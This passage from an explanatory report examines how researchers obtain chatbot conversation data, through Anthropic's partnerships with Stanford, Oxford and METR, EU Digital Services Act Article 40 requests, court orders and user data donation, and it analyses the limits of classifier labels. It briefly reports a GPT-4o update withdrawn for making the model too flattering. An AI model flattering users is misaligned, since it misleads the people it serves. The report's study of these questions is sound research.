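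Anthropic staff read every cluster description before passing the results on. They redacted or removed 1.9% of Stanford's clusters (covering 4.28% of conversations), 3.33% of Oxford's (3.85%) and 1.8% of METR's (2.96%), and told the groups why. Anthropic says it redacted descriptions of misuse only when they revealed how users had got round its safeguards. The Oxford figure excludes one question, which Anthropic withheld because it strongly suspected poor wording had produced misleading clusters.

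The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and send a first draft. Anthropic asked for some corrections to the drafts' descriptions of its tool. In August it published the same results the groups had received, after outside privacy specialists had tried and failed to identify any users. Anthropic found that the process was slow by an AI company's standards and took a lot of staff time. Stanford's paper came out in November, nine months after the partnerships began. At the start of December, Anthropic's page still described the Oxford and METR papers as unfinished.

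### What the three groups found

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May. Claude sorted tasks by how much was at stake, from easily discarded private notes to legal filings and contracts. Of the conversations with a task Claude could assess, 44% had consequences for other people or were hard to undo, and another 12% were high-stakes. Legal and financial questions ranked highest. In 72% of conversations the user led the work and Claude assisted, and users more often reworked Claude's output than copied it unchanged.

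Anthropic wrote in its summary that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, but the share of all conversations is about 37%. The higher figure leaves out the 34% of conversations that contained no task Claude could rank. Similarly, Shao and colleagues write in their abstract that Claude actively taught the user in 67% of conversations, but that figure covers only the 175,000 in which the user was trying to learn something. Among all conversations, it is 47%.

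The Stanford team also found "friction", meaning anything that slowed the user down, in about half of all conversations. Most commonly, the user left something out and Claude then misunderstood the request. Of the conversations in which users challenged Claude's reasoning, 81.5% had a productive outcome. But people who know enough to challenge Claude probably know enough to get a good result anyway, so advising everyone to challenge it more might not help.

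In Oxford's early results on how people feel while using Claude, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time than older ones.

### When the classifier is wrong

All these figures depend on Claude's labels. A classifier can miss real cases or raise false alarms, and for anything rare, the false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other conversations that it correctly does not flag.

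Suppose Claude favours a candidate in 1% of 250,000 conversations, and the classifier that looks for this has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. It finds 2,250 of the 2,500 real cases. But it also flags 3% of the other 247,500 conversations, which makes 7,425 false alarms. Write p for the true rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The measured rate is

m = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) = 0.009 + 0.0297 ≈ 3.9%

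The study would report almost four times the true rate, and more than three quarters of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. If researchers know how accurate the classifier is, they can recover the true rate:

p = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.0387 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 1%

This correction is very sensitive to specificity. A researcher who thought specificity was 98% would get a corrected rate of 2.1% instead of 1%, and one who thought it was 96% would get a negative rate. If she estimates specificity by reading 1,000 conversations without the behaviour, her margin of error will be about one percentage point either way, so she can't distinguish a true rate of zero from one of 2%. She would have to read about 28,000 conversations to narrow the margin to 0.2 points.

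Reading a sample of the conversations that the classifier flagged would take less work. After reading 500, she would know the share of real cases to within about four percentage points, which would put the rate of correctly flagged conversations between roughly 0.8% and 1.0%. She would still have to estimate how many cases the classifier missed, but the sample alone would have shown that 3.9% was far too high.

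The partners in the pilot could do neither, because they never saw a Claude conversation. They could measure accuracy on WildChat, but Anthropic reports that WildChat conversations are more casual and creative than Claude's, and that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude data. A classifier's false positive rate could therefore be much higher on Claude data than on WildChat.

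Stanford's check was also very small. For each question, the team labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared the labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The labels matched 56% of the time at first. The team then reworded the questions until the model got all ten right, but that score is weak evidence of accuracy on new conversations, because the team had used those ten to improve the wording. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with an accuracy of only 74%. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of conversations, a random sample of ten will usually contain no examples of it.

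Two separately worded questions in the study gave nearly the same share of high-stakes conversations, 7.9% and 7.8%. This is somewhat reassuring, but both questions used the same definition, and a model that applied it wrongly for one would probably do so for the other. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not validate their labels on Claude data. They expect only a small number of errors, but their evidence doesn't establish this.

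Anthropic is more cautious in its own guidance. It warns that Claude tends to find a problem when asked to look for one and can exaggerate it in the description, for example by calling legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Stanford reduced this risk by first asking whether a conversation contained any friction. Anthropic had tested the tool's accuracy on topics of conversation, but not on questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. Oxford's study is about those questions, so its results need particular caution.

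Researchers who can read the text are better able to check and improve their classifiers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with the OpenAI study, used donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and checked each of its classifiers against human labels. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that its classifier improved substantially when given several conversations by the same user. Anthropic's tool labels each conversation separately, so it can't use that context.

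Anthropic can check Claude's labels in ways that its partners cannot. In an earlier in-house study, its staff compared Claude's labels with human ones on conversations that users had chosen to share, for example by submitting feedback. People who submit feedback may differ from other users, but they are at least using Claude. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic checked labels against automatic records and found that code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code. It could run such checks for outside groups and give them the error rates without showing them any conversations.

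### Why the results are rarely causal

Even with better labels, the partners would only have had a description of conversations. Suppose one of them had found that 2% of conversations in October 2026 concerned the midterms, and that Claude favoured one candidate in a tenth of those. That finding would be worth publishing, but the partner could not have surveyed the users, looked at how they voted, or found them again in November, because the results contain no data on individual users.

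Each run also draws a new sample, so a second study would cover different people. Anthropic regards this as a protection, since nobody can combine two studies to identify a user, and says it would have to reconsider the privacy risks if it ever supported research that followed people over time. Researchers could ask Claude whether a user changed their mind during a conversation, but Claude would judge from the text alone and could not tell whether the change lasted.

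Even correlations within the conversations are hard to interpret. For example, Claude's warmth may improve users' moods, or Claude may reply more warmly to users who are already in a good mood. Shao and colleagues recommend active engagement with Claude's output partly because it is associated with "greater learning gains", but their data cover only Claude's teaching and users' requests for explanations, with no test of what users learned.

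### METR's comparison of two models

METR's study comes closest to a causal design, because Anthropic chose a period that included the release of a new Claude model. The release date did not depend on how any individual programmer was doing, so a sudden change in the time people saved could be an effect of the new model.

METR had good reason to try this. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that METR's first randomised trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 20% in early 2025. The second trial became unreliable because more and more programmers refused to join a study that required them to do some tasks without AI.

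The method resembles the one in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which covered seven of its own staff. A language model reads a record of the work and estimates how long it would have taken without AI:

Time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, which METR considered a soft upper limit on the real gains. It had checked the model's estimates against only 34 human ones, and the two typically agreed to within a factor of two to three. An error of that size would not necessarily spoil a comparison between models. If Claude estimates every task at twice its real length, the factor doubles for both models and their ratio stays the same. The comparison fails if the error differs between the models, for instance because the newer one writes longer code that looks like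 more work.

A change in what people ask for is a bigger problem. Suppose a programmer uses the old model to finish a two-hour task in one hour, a factor of 2. With the new model, the same task still takes her an hour, but she spends a second hour getting the model to build a dashboard that would have taken six hours by hand and that she would otherwise never have built. Her factor is now 8/2 = 4, although the new model saved her no more time on the work she had to do. This worry is realistic, because for one METR employee, work that would not have happened without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight code changes.

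The estimate of time spent with AI is also incomplete. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, which METR based its method on, could not measure what people did outside the chat, such as correcting the output afterwards. If the new model's code needs less correction, the method will miss part of the model's benefit.

METR must also decide whom to compare. It could compare sessions with the new and old models in the same week, but users choose their model and may keep the new one for hard tasks. It could instead compare all users before the release with all users after it, but the result would then include the effects of anything else that happened at the time. Hua (2026) gives an example in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and from 16 to 20 April a fault in Claude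 Code affected both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. Anthropic has not said which release METR's sample covered. If it was the Opus 4.7 release, a comparison by date could mistake the effects of the fault for effects of the new model.

Hua studied the same kind of change without Anthropic's help, using public records that let her follow the same programmers over time. The records came from GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to shared code and someone accepts, or merges, them. Among 1,208 programmers who switched models at one of five Claude upgrades in 2026, the share of proposed changes merged within a week changed by −0.9 percentage points (interval −1.9 to 0.2). Hua also studied a 19-day period in June when a US export control directive cut off access to a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Having that model raised the share by an estimated 1.4 points (interval −1.4 to 4.3).

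These results don't contradict METR's. The programmers who switched were already getting about 94.5% of their changes merged, mostly by merging them themselves, so that rate could not rise much. Finishing the same work in half the time also wouldn't change the merge rate. Programmers might use the time they saved to write more code, and Hua estimated that the number of merged changes per week rose by 2.4%, with an interval from −4.9% to 10.2%. That is evidence against a large increase in finished work, but people could still have saved a good deal of time. Hua also found no sign that people gave the new models harder tasks, at least judging by the length of the task descriptions, the number of files they mentioned and the share of new features.

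Anthropic could have made METR's comparison much stronger by giving the new model to a random half of users two weeks before the rest. METR would then have needed only the totals for each half, which the tool can produce without showing anyone a conversation. The fault in April would have affected both halves, and users' choice of model would no longer have mattered. METR would still have had to check whether Claude judges the two models' work by the same standard. METR has compared Claude's estimates with known times from an earlier study of programmers and found a correlation, but estimates that correlate with known times could still favor the newer model.

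## Requesting data by law: the EU Digital Services Act and other statutes

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the researchers they worked with and decided what those researchers could see. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act instead requires the largest online services to provide data for certain kinds of research. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated them. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026.

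### Public and non-public data

Paragraph 12 of the article gives researchers a right to data that anyone can see on a service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must provide the data without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Both academics and researchers at nonprofit groups can apply. The right is useful for studying social media, but it provides little data on chatbots. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that it covers whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which doesn't include a voter's conversation about the candidates.

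Paragraph 4 covers data that the public can't see. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) mentions exposure logs, which record what each user saw, and companies' records of the content they moderated. Only vetted researchers can get such data, and a national regulator must approve both the researcher and the project.

Both rights are limited to research on "systemic risks" in the EU. The law's list of these risks includes harm to elections and civic debate, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. Studies of how chatbots affect loneliness or voting would fit, but METR's question about how much time Claude saves programmers would be much harder to fit.

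The researchers themselves can be anywhere in the world, as *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains. An American team could therefore apply for data to study ChatGPT's effect on the French presidential election in spring 2027, but not its effect on the US midterms.

### How a request for non-public data works

A researcher applies through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. She can apply to the one in her own country or the one where the company has its EU base, but the regulator in the company's country makes the decision. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. It would presumably also decide on requests for ChatGPT data, because OpenAI's EU subsidiary is in Dublin.

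Applicants must belong to a research organisation, which can include a civil society group that does scientific research. They must disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the requested data, for the requested period, to study a systemic risk or a company's measures against one. If they could get the same data elsewhere, they must explain why the other source would not be sufficient.

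The researcher must also be independent of commercial interests, and disclosing such interests is not enough, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*. Most of the team behind OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use would not meet this requirement, and the academics in Meta's 2020 election study who had financial ties to the company might not either.

If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the start and end dates for access, and how the researcher will see the data. The company might transfer files to her, or she might have to work inside a secure system. Irish law then also requires the company to provide access, as shown in the Law Reform Commission's updated text of the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009).

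The company can ask for changes to a data request only by arguing that it doesn't have the data, or that providing access would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide access. If the regulator refuses the change, the company can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator doesn't have to take part or accept the outcome. The time limits come from the Act and from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which contains the detailed rules.

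| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Regulator | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Ask for the request to be amended | Company | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Regulator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Regulator and company | 20 working days |
| Complete the mediation | Regulator and company, with the researcher if the regulator invites her | 40 working days |

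If every step takes the maximum time allowed without an extension, the process takes 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or about 33 weeks. A researcher who applied on 4 January 2027 could wait until late April for the regulator's decision, and until late August for the end of a dispute. Public holidays would lengthen the wait, as would a lawsuit, which the company can start at any time. She could still study the French election with records from the spring, but only if OpenAI had kept them.

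The company has to supply documentation with the data, such as codebooks and change logs, and it can't restrict which software the researcher uses. But under the regulator's conditions, the researcher may not show the data to a journal's reviewers or reuse it for another project. A new colleague who needs access must submit a new application, and so must the original team if it needs more time. Researchers who want to compare two services must apply separately for each.

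Journal reviewers can check the design and code of an Article 40 study, but they would need their own approval to rerun the analysis. Peer review is therefore weaker than it was for Meta's 2020 study. Other researchers can apply to reanalyse that study's data in Michigan.

### No known delivery by September 2026

The right to non-public data was due to take effect on 17 February 2024. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, applied that day for data about chatbots and the European Parliament elections. But the Commission had not yet adopted the detailed procedure, and the process opened only on 29 October 2025, more than a year after the elections.

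Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were among the first applicants. In *If at first you don't succeed*, they describe how their team at two Dutch universities requested TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election to find out whether paid influencers and political livestreams had unfairly boosted some candidates. The request covered public posts that were hard to collect and non-public data such as TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. The team applied on 28 October 2025, when the portal became available, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later.

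The application failed on five of seven conditions. The team had not proved its affiliation, shown enough independence from commercial interests, or met the security requirements. It also had not justified the data and dates it requested, or explained well enough what it would publish. The proof of affiliation failed only because the documents were in the wrong language. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* states that the regulator accepts only English and Irish.

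Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for the rejection, because they treated the application like a grant proposal rather than a legal request that a company could challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This is good advice, but large universities can follow it more easily. The applicants were not entirely at fault, since the Irish regulator did not publish its guidance for applicants until February 2026, the same month it rejected their application.

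By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access but that regulators were getting closer to granting it.

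In the week the process opened, AlgorithmWatch requested data on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. The request is still pending. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the group wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read only the summary. It fears that news sites will lose the visitors they depend on.

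Even a complete answer would not establish how the summaries affect clicks, because Google doesn't show them at random. People who search for a simple fact may get a summary more often and would have clicked on fewer links anyway. If Google has tested withholding summaries from a random group of users, the results would be much more informative than the overall counts.

Sources conflict on whether AlgorithmWatch has received its data. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September 2026 that the group was already using its access as a vetted researcher, but AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only an application. On 16 September, Bruns (2026) summarised a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* and reported that regulators had approved no applications for non-public data. The law firm Matheson's *Article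 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, written some time after the February guidance, reports that the Irish regulator had not yet issued a reasoned request.

The most likely explanation is that Vermeulen and Lemoine mistook a pending application for access. If so, nobody had received non-public data ten and a half months after the process opened. By then the ordinary deadline of 80 working days had also passed for all 49 applications counted in May, so regulators must have rejected each one, extended its deadline, or sent it back for more work. Bruns reports that regulators go through several rounds with applicants before considering approval. Anyone can check for later approvals on the portal, where regulators must publish an overview of each reasoned request.

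### What companies object to

Companies opposed the access rules while the Commission was drafting them, arguing that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it carelessly. Bruns points out that the same companies regularly sell data. This weakens the objection for social media posts, but has little bearing on chatbot conversations, which are far more private.

The Commission's main answer is that regulators should adapt the form of access to the risk. If transferring files is too dangerous, for example, a regulator can require the researcher to work in a secure system that logs her activity. Under the delegated regulation, commercial considerations should not automatically justify a refusal, though they can justify stricter conditions. A developer worried about competitors should therefore argue about security measures rather than whether researchers get the data.

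Neither the Act nor the delegated regulation defines "data", so companies can also interpret the word narrowly. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies prefer it to mean aggregated, anonymised datasets that they designed in advance. For the voter question, a monthly count of political conversations would be far less useful than a record of which model answered each user. But the delegated regulation's examples of data include individual users' histories of what they saw, so a company would struggle to argue that only totals qualify.

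A company that thinks an applicant should get no data at all can't use the amendment procedure to refuse the request. Matheson suggests that the company may have to appeal in Ireland as soon as it receives the reasoned request, and expects case law to develop quickly. Lawsuits may therefore delay the release of data under the first approvals.

### The cases against X

So far, enforcement has mostly concerned public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were in breach of their obligation to give researchers access to such data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for breaching the same obligation and partly over its verification badges and archive of advertisements. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission found X accepted only 4.7% of requests.

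Independent figures also show that X is unusually restrictive. Bruns reports that, in a tracker run by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Researchers report the outcomes of their applications voluntarily, so the tracker's figures may not match the Commission's.

The fine also became part of a political dispute. On 28 January 2026, the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's reasoning and called it a secret censorship decision. In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) describe this as part of a long campaign to portray all EU digital regulation as censorship.

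Three weeks later, researchers themselves won a case against X. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit in Berlin, wanted to search X's public posts for coordinated fake accounts and foreign interference around Hungary's April 2026 election, but X refused. On 17 February the Higher Regional Court of Berlin ordered X to provide access through its API, without quotas, until 30 June. Alvarado Rincón and her co-authors work for the two groups behind the case, so their account of it comes from the winning side.

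X argued that German courts had no jurisdiction and that the researchers should sue in Ireland, where its EU company is based. The court disagreed. It treated the refusal to provide data as a civil wrong, for which people can sue where they suffer the harm. The ruling matters because few research projects could afford to litigate in Ireland. X also argued that only individuals could be researchers, that the nonprofit was an activist organisation, and that the nonprofit's data protection was inadequate. The court rejected these arguments too, and noted that X had not specified what was wrong with the data protection.

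The nonprofit had sued X in 2024 over an earlier election project and lost because it had waited too long to go to court. German courts may doubt that a case is urgent if the applicant waits more than a month or two. This time the researchers gave X strict deadlines, sued as soon as it refused, and won about two months before the vote.

The ruling doesn't bind other German courts or courts in other countries. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that EU case law has not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the Act against the largest platforms in court. The Commission can enforce it with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. But it looks for systematic breaches and doesn't rule on individual researchers' requests, so a researcher studying an upcoming election may have no quick alternative to a national court.

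The Berlin strategy probably also wouldn't speed up a request for ChatGPT's non-public data. The company decides whether to grant access under paragraph 12, and a court can overrule it, but under paragraph 4 the company doesn't have to give the researcher anything until the regulator sends a reasoned request. Suing OpenAI therefore wouldn't help if the regulator is slow.

### Does ChatGPT's designation cover ordinary chat?

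The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because it can search the web. The Act was written before most people had used a chatbot and has no category for them. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million EU users, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI must comply with the additional obligations, including Article 40, from January 2027.

Many ChatGPT conversations involve no search. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which leaves some doubt about whether researchers can request records of ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages.

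That comparison suggests chat might fall outside the designation. But the Act also requires companies to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be one. This seems persuasive, since the same model writes answers with and without a search, and a user may not notice whether it searched. Snapchat's messages, by contrast, come from other people. Neither the Commission nor a court has decided the question.

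A narrow reading, which would give researchers access only to search records, would reduce the amount of data and could also produce false results about the effect of a new model. Suppose that ChatGPT has 1,000 political conversations under an old model and 1,000 under a new one, and that 100 in each set contain a one-sided answer. The old model searches the web in 500 of its conversations, including 50 of the one-sided ones. The new model searches in 250, also including 50 one-sided ones. A researcher who could see only conversations with a search would find that the one-sided share had doubled from 10% to 20%, although across all conversations it was 10% under both models.

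The designation also applies only to ChatGPT. Slaughter and May say this is the first time the Act's strictest rules have covered a generative AI service. Google Search is also designated, which is why AlgorithmWatch could ask about AI Overviews, but Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini app are not. If voters moved from ChatGPT to Gemini during a campaign, a vetted researcher could see that they had left ChatGPT but could not demand records of Gemini's answers to them.

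### Records worth requesting

A researcher studying a chatbot's effect on voters would first want a history of model versions, with the date of each change and the share of users who received it, so that she doesn't treat two different models as one. She would also want exposure records showing which version answered which user and what it said. The delegated regulation's examples of data that researchers can request include change logs and individual exposure histories, although these examples were written with social media in mind.

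The most valuable item on its list is the results of A/B tests, a company's experiments with different versions of its product. If OpenAI has randomly assigned users to two models, the assignment removes confounding, and a researcher can estimate how the choice of model affected anything the logs record. She could test, for instance, whether people who got the new model asked fewer follow-up questions about the election or opened fewer of the sources it cited.

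A researcher who wants data from a company's internal experiment has to know, or guess, that the experiment exists. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Bruns reports that these are still superficial. Researchers can ask for data that isn't in a catalogue, so she could request all experiments in a certain period that changed how ChatGPT answered political questions. But the regulator has to find her request necessary and proportionate, which is difficult to show for data she can't describe. Wagner saw the same problem inside Meta's 2020 research partnership.

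To measure political views, the researcher has to link data from the company's experiment to a survey. The delegated regulation supports combining a company's data with other sources, and participants could consent to the link. But she would usually learn of the experiment after it had ended, too late to ask people what they thought at the time.

One solution is to have a survey panel already running. Suppose she surveys 20,000 EU users of ChatGPT every month, and later learns that OpenAI tested a new model on a random 1% of its users. Only about 200 of her participants will have had the new model. For groups of unequal size, the minimum detectable effect is

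MDE ≈ 2.8 × √(1/200 + 1/19,800) ≈ 0.20 standard deviations

Adjusting for earlier answers that correlate at 0.8 with later ones would reduce this to 0.12. If OpenAI had tested the model on half of its users, the figure would have been 0.04, or 0.024 with the same adjustment. A test on 1% of OpenAI's EU search users would have included about 1.6 million people, so OpenAI could have measured clicks extremely precisely while the researcher learned almost nothing about opinions.

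### No power to order an experiment

Article 40 gives researchers a right to data that a company already has. It does not let a researcher or regulator make the company assign users at random, keep a holdout group, or ask users a survey question. The delegated regulation gives the non-existence of data as an example of a valid reason for a company to seek an amendment to a data request. If OpenAI releases a new model to everyone on the same day, a vetted researcher can get the release date and the conversations before and after it, but there will be no comparison group.

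A company that never logged which model answered a user can't hand over that information, and Article 40 doesn't oblige it to start logging it. The law could even discourage a company from running experiments whose results it would rather not share, though developers are unlikely to give up experiments for this reason because they rely on them to improve their products.

Other parts of the Act may lead companies to produce new evidence. OpenAI will have to assess systemic risks every year and before it releases features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act lists testing algorithms as one way to reduce risks, so OpenAI might run an experiment to show that a safeguard works, and researchers could request the results. But OpenAI would choose the design, and it could decide to check only the model's answers and not measure any effect on users.

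The Commission has more power than researchers do. When it investigates a company, it can order the company to keep documents. In January 2025 it told X to preserve records of changes to its recommendation algorithm for the rest of that year, which is close to requiring a change log. A company can also avoid a fine by making binding commitments, and in principle one of these could be a holdout that outside researchers help to design. However, researchers would have no right to demand this, since it would depend on the company offering it under pressure.

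Ohme and Seiling's claim that platform research no longer depends on corporate discretion is true of the legal right to existing data, although researchers had yet to receive any non-public data by September 2026. Experiments inside the product, which are most needed to answer the voter question, still depend on the company's discretion.

### Britain and the United States

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a similar right by making regulations that require online services to give information to independent researchers studying online safety. Until ministers make those regulations, researchers can't demand any information under the Act. Even with regulations in place, a study of voters' opinions might not count as research on online safety.

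The UK evidently had no working scheme by September 2026. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) describes the conclusions of an expert group set up by Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme. After gathering evidence for a year, the group found that researchers still faced significant barriers, and it proposed steps towards a secure system of access.

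Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, uses Meta as an example of why access to data matters. In August 2026 the company agreed to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers as part of a legal settlement, which still needed a court's approval. The UK government expects similar protections for British users. Without Meta's data, outside researchers would struggle to find out whether teenagers spent less time on the apps or switched the limits off.

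In the United States, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have required platforms to supply data for research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. Senators introduced the bill in 2022 and again in 2023, but it has not become law. It probably would not have covered ChatGPT, because it defined a platform as a service where people mainly interact with content from other users.

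American courts, however, have ordered the release of the kind of data that Article 40 has yet to deliver. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to give them 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI objected that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant to the case and that handing them over would invade users' privacy. The court found that removing identifying details and keeping the material confidential were sufficient protection.

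If 3.9% of these conversations are political, as in the public collections that Zu studied, the sample contains about 780,000 political conversations. But the publishers' lawyers and experts may use the data only for the lawsuit, so they can't give it to a political scientist. The data also doesn't include what users believed or how they voted.

The same court had already required OpenAI to preserve new conversations from May to September 2025, even if users deleted them. Article 40 gives researchers no comparable power. But the court was protecting evidence for a particular dispute, and many users were unhappy to learn that their deleted conversations still existed.

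Researchers also can't count on lawsuits to reveal a company's own experiments, although one revealed Meta's Project Mercury. Plaintiffs look for evidence that helps them win, and many cases settle before the documents become public.

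## Collecting data from users: donation and public chat collections

Users can get copies of their own conversations without suing OpenAI or waiting for a regulator, so the developer has much less control over data donation than over a partnership or an Article 40 request. Researchers can also use public collections of chats that people agreed to release, the best known of which is WildChat.

### From the user's account to the researcher

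Two articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) help users obtain data to donate. Article 15 lets people see the personal data a company holds about them, and its third paragraph entitles them to a copy. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) cites that paragraph as the basis for chatbot donations. Article 20 lets people receive the data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format and move it to another service. Article 15 is the safer basis for a chatbot study because the chatbot's replies may not count as data the user "provided". Half of the 300 donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally doesn't apply, so they presumably relied on OpenAI offering the same export everywhere.

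*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, lists the steps for donating ChatGPT conversations. Donors open ChatGPT's settings, find the data controls, request an export and confirm it. Within minutes they get an email with a link to a compressed folder. They then unzip the folder, find the one file that contains their conversations, and upload it to the researchers' site. None of these steps is difficult, but people can give up at several points.

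Participants in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) saw the instructions for exporting their data only after they had consented to take part. Before consenting, they read which data the researchers wanted, that some risk of a confidentiality breach would remain, and that they could withdraw at any time.

Ideally, software filters the file on the donor's device before the researchers receive anything. Port, an open-source tool developed by researchers in the Netherlands, extracts the parts a study needs and shows them to the donor, who can remove items or decline to donate. For the voter question, a filter could keep the political conversations and discard the rest, but the researchers would not find out what they had lost if it missed some. Voncken instead received whole conversation files and then masked email addresses, phone numbers and bank account numbers.

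The last step is to link the file to a survey, usually through a code that the donor enters in both places. Voncken skipped this step to protect donors' anonymity, so the thesis compares 24 donated files with the answers of 24 survey respondents, who may not be the same people. Paragraph-length prompts were 54 percentage points more common in the survey answers than in the files, which contained many more one-line prompts. Without the link, this gap could mean that people misjudge how they write to ChatGPT, or simply that the two groups wrote differently. A study of voters needs the link to match donors' conversations with their votes, which only the survey records.

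### What an export contains and omits

According to *Bowling with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT users who request their data receive their profile details, conversations, a list of chats they have shared, their ratings of replies, and files they uploaded or generated. Each message includes its time and the name of the model used. The researchers did not collect the profile file, which contains names and phone numbers, and they made everything except the conversations optional.

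The model's name in an export is useful, but it doesn't identify the exact version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days after finding that it had made the model too flattering. Both versions had the same name. The export also lacks OpenAI's hidden instructions to ChatGPT and any record of which company experiments the user was in. Conversations the user has deleted are normally missing too, so donated histories may underrepresent chats that users found embarrassing.

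Donors can also supply records of what they did on rival products, which no developer has. Some donors in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) gave researchers their Google and YouTube exports along with their ChatGPT histories. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used donated conversations with Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as well as ChatGPT. A voter who switched from ChatGPT to Gemini during a campaign could donate her conversations about it from both.

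Researchers can also ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records chats as they happen. The experiment on X's feed used a similar extension to record posts. An extension can save conversations that users later delete and record which links they open. But it misses whatever they do in the phone app, and it may stop working when the company redesigns its website. People may also write differently when they know someone is recording them. Exported conversations avoid this last problem if they took place before the donor heard of the study.

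### Who has donated

Voncken recruited through the intranet of a company with about 100 employees and through Instagram posts that reached an estimated 2,000 people. Of the 93 people who started the survey, 80 finished it, 51 opened the donation page and 24 uploaded a file. Donors could win a voucher, but the 24 were only 30% of those who finished the survey and about 1% of the people the announcements reached. People tend to regard chatbot conversations as more sensitive than emails or social media posts, so donation rates from social media research may overstate the rates for chatbot conversations.

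Larger studies have mostly found donors through companies that pay people for online tasks or for their data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* recruited on one such site, Prolific, and paid $5 for the conversations and $2 for a survey. It accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excluded occasional users. Of the 300 donors, 61% were men and only four were 65 or older. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used a similar site, Clickworker, to recruit people in countries that earlier research had neglected. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) obtained ChatGPT and Gemini conversations from Measure Protocol, a firm that pays people to share their data.

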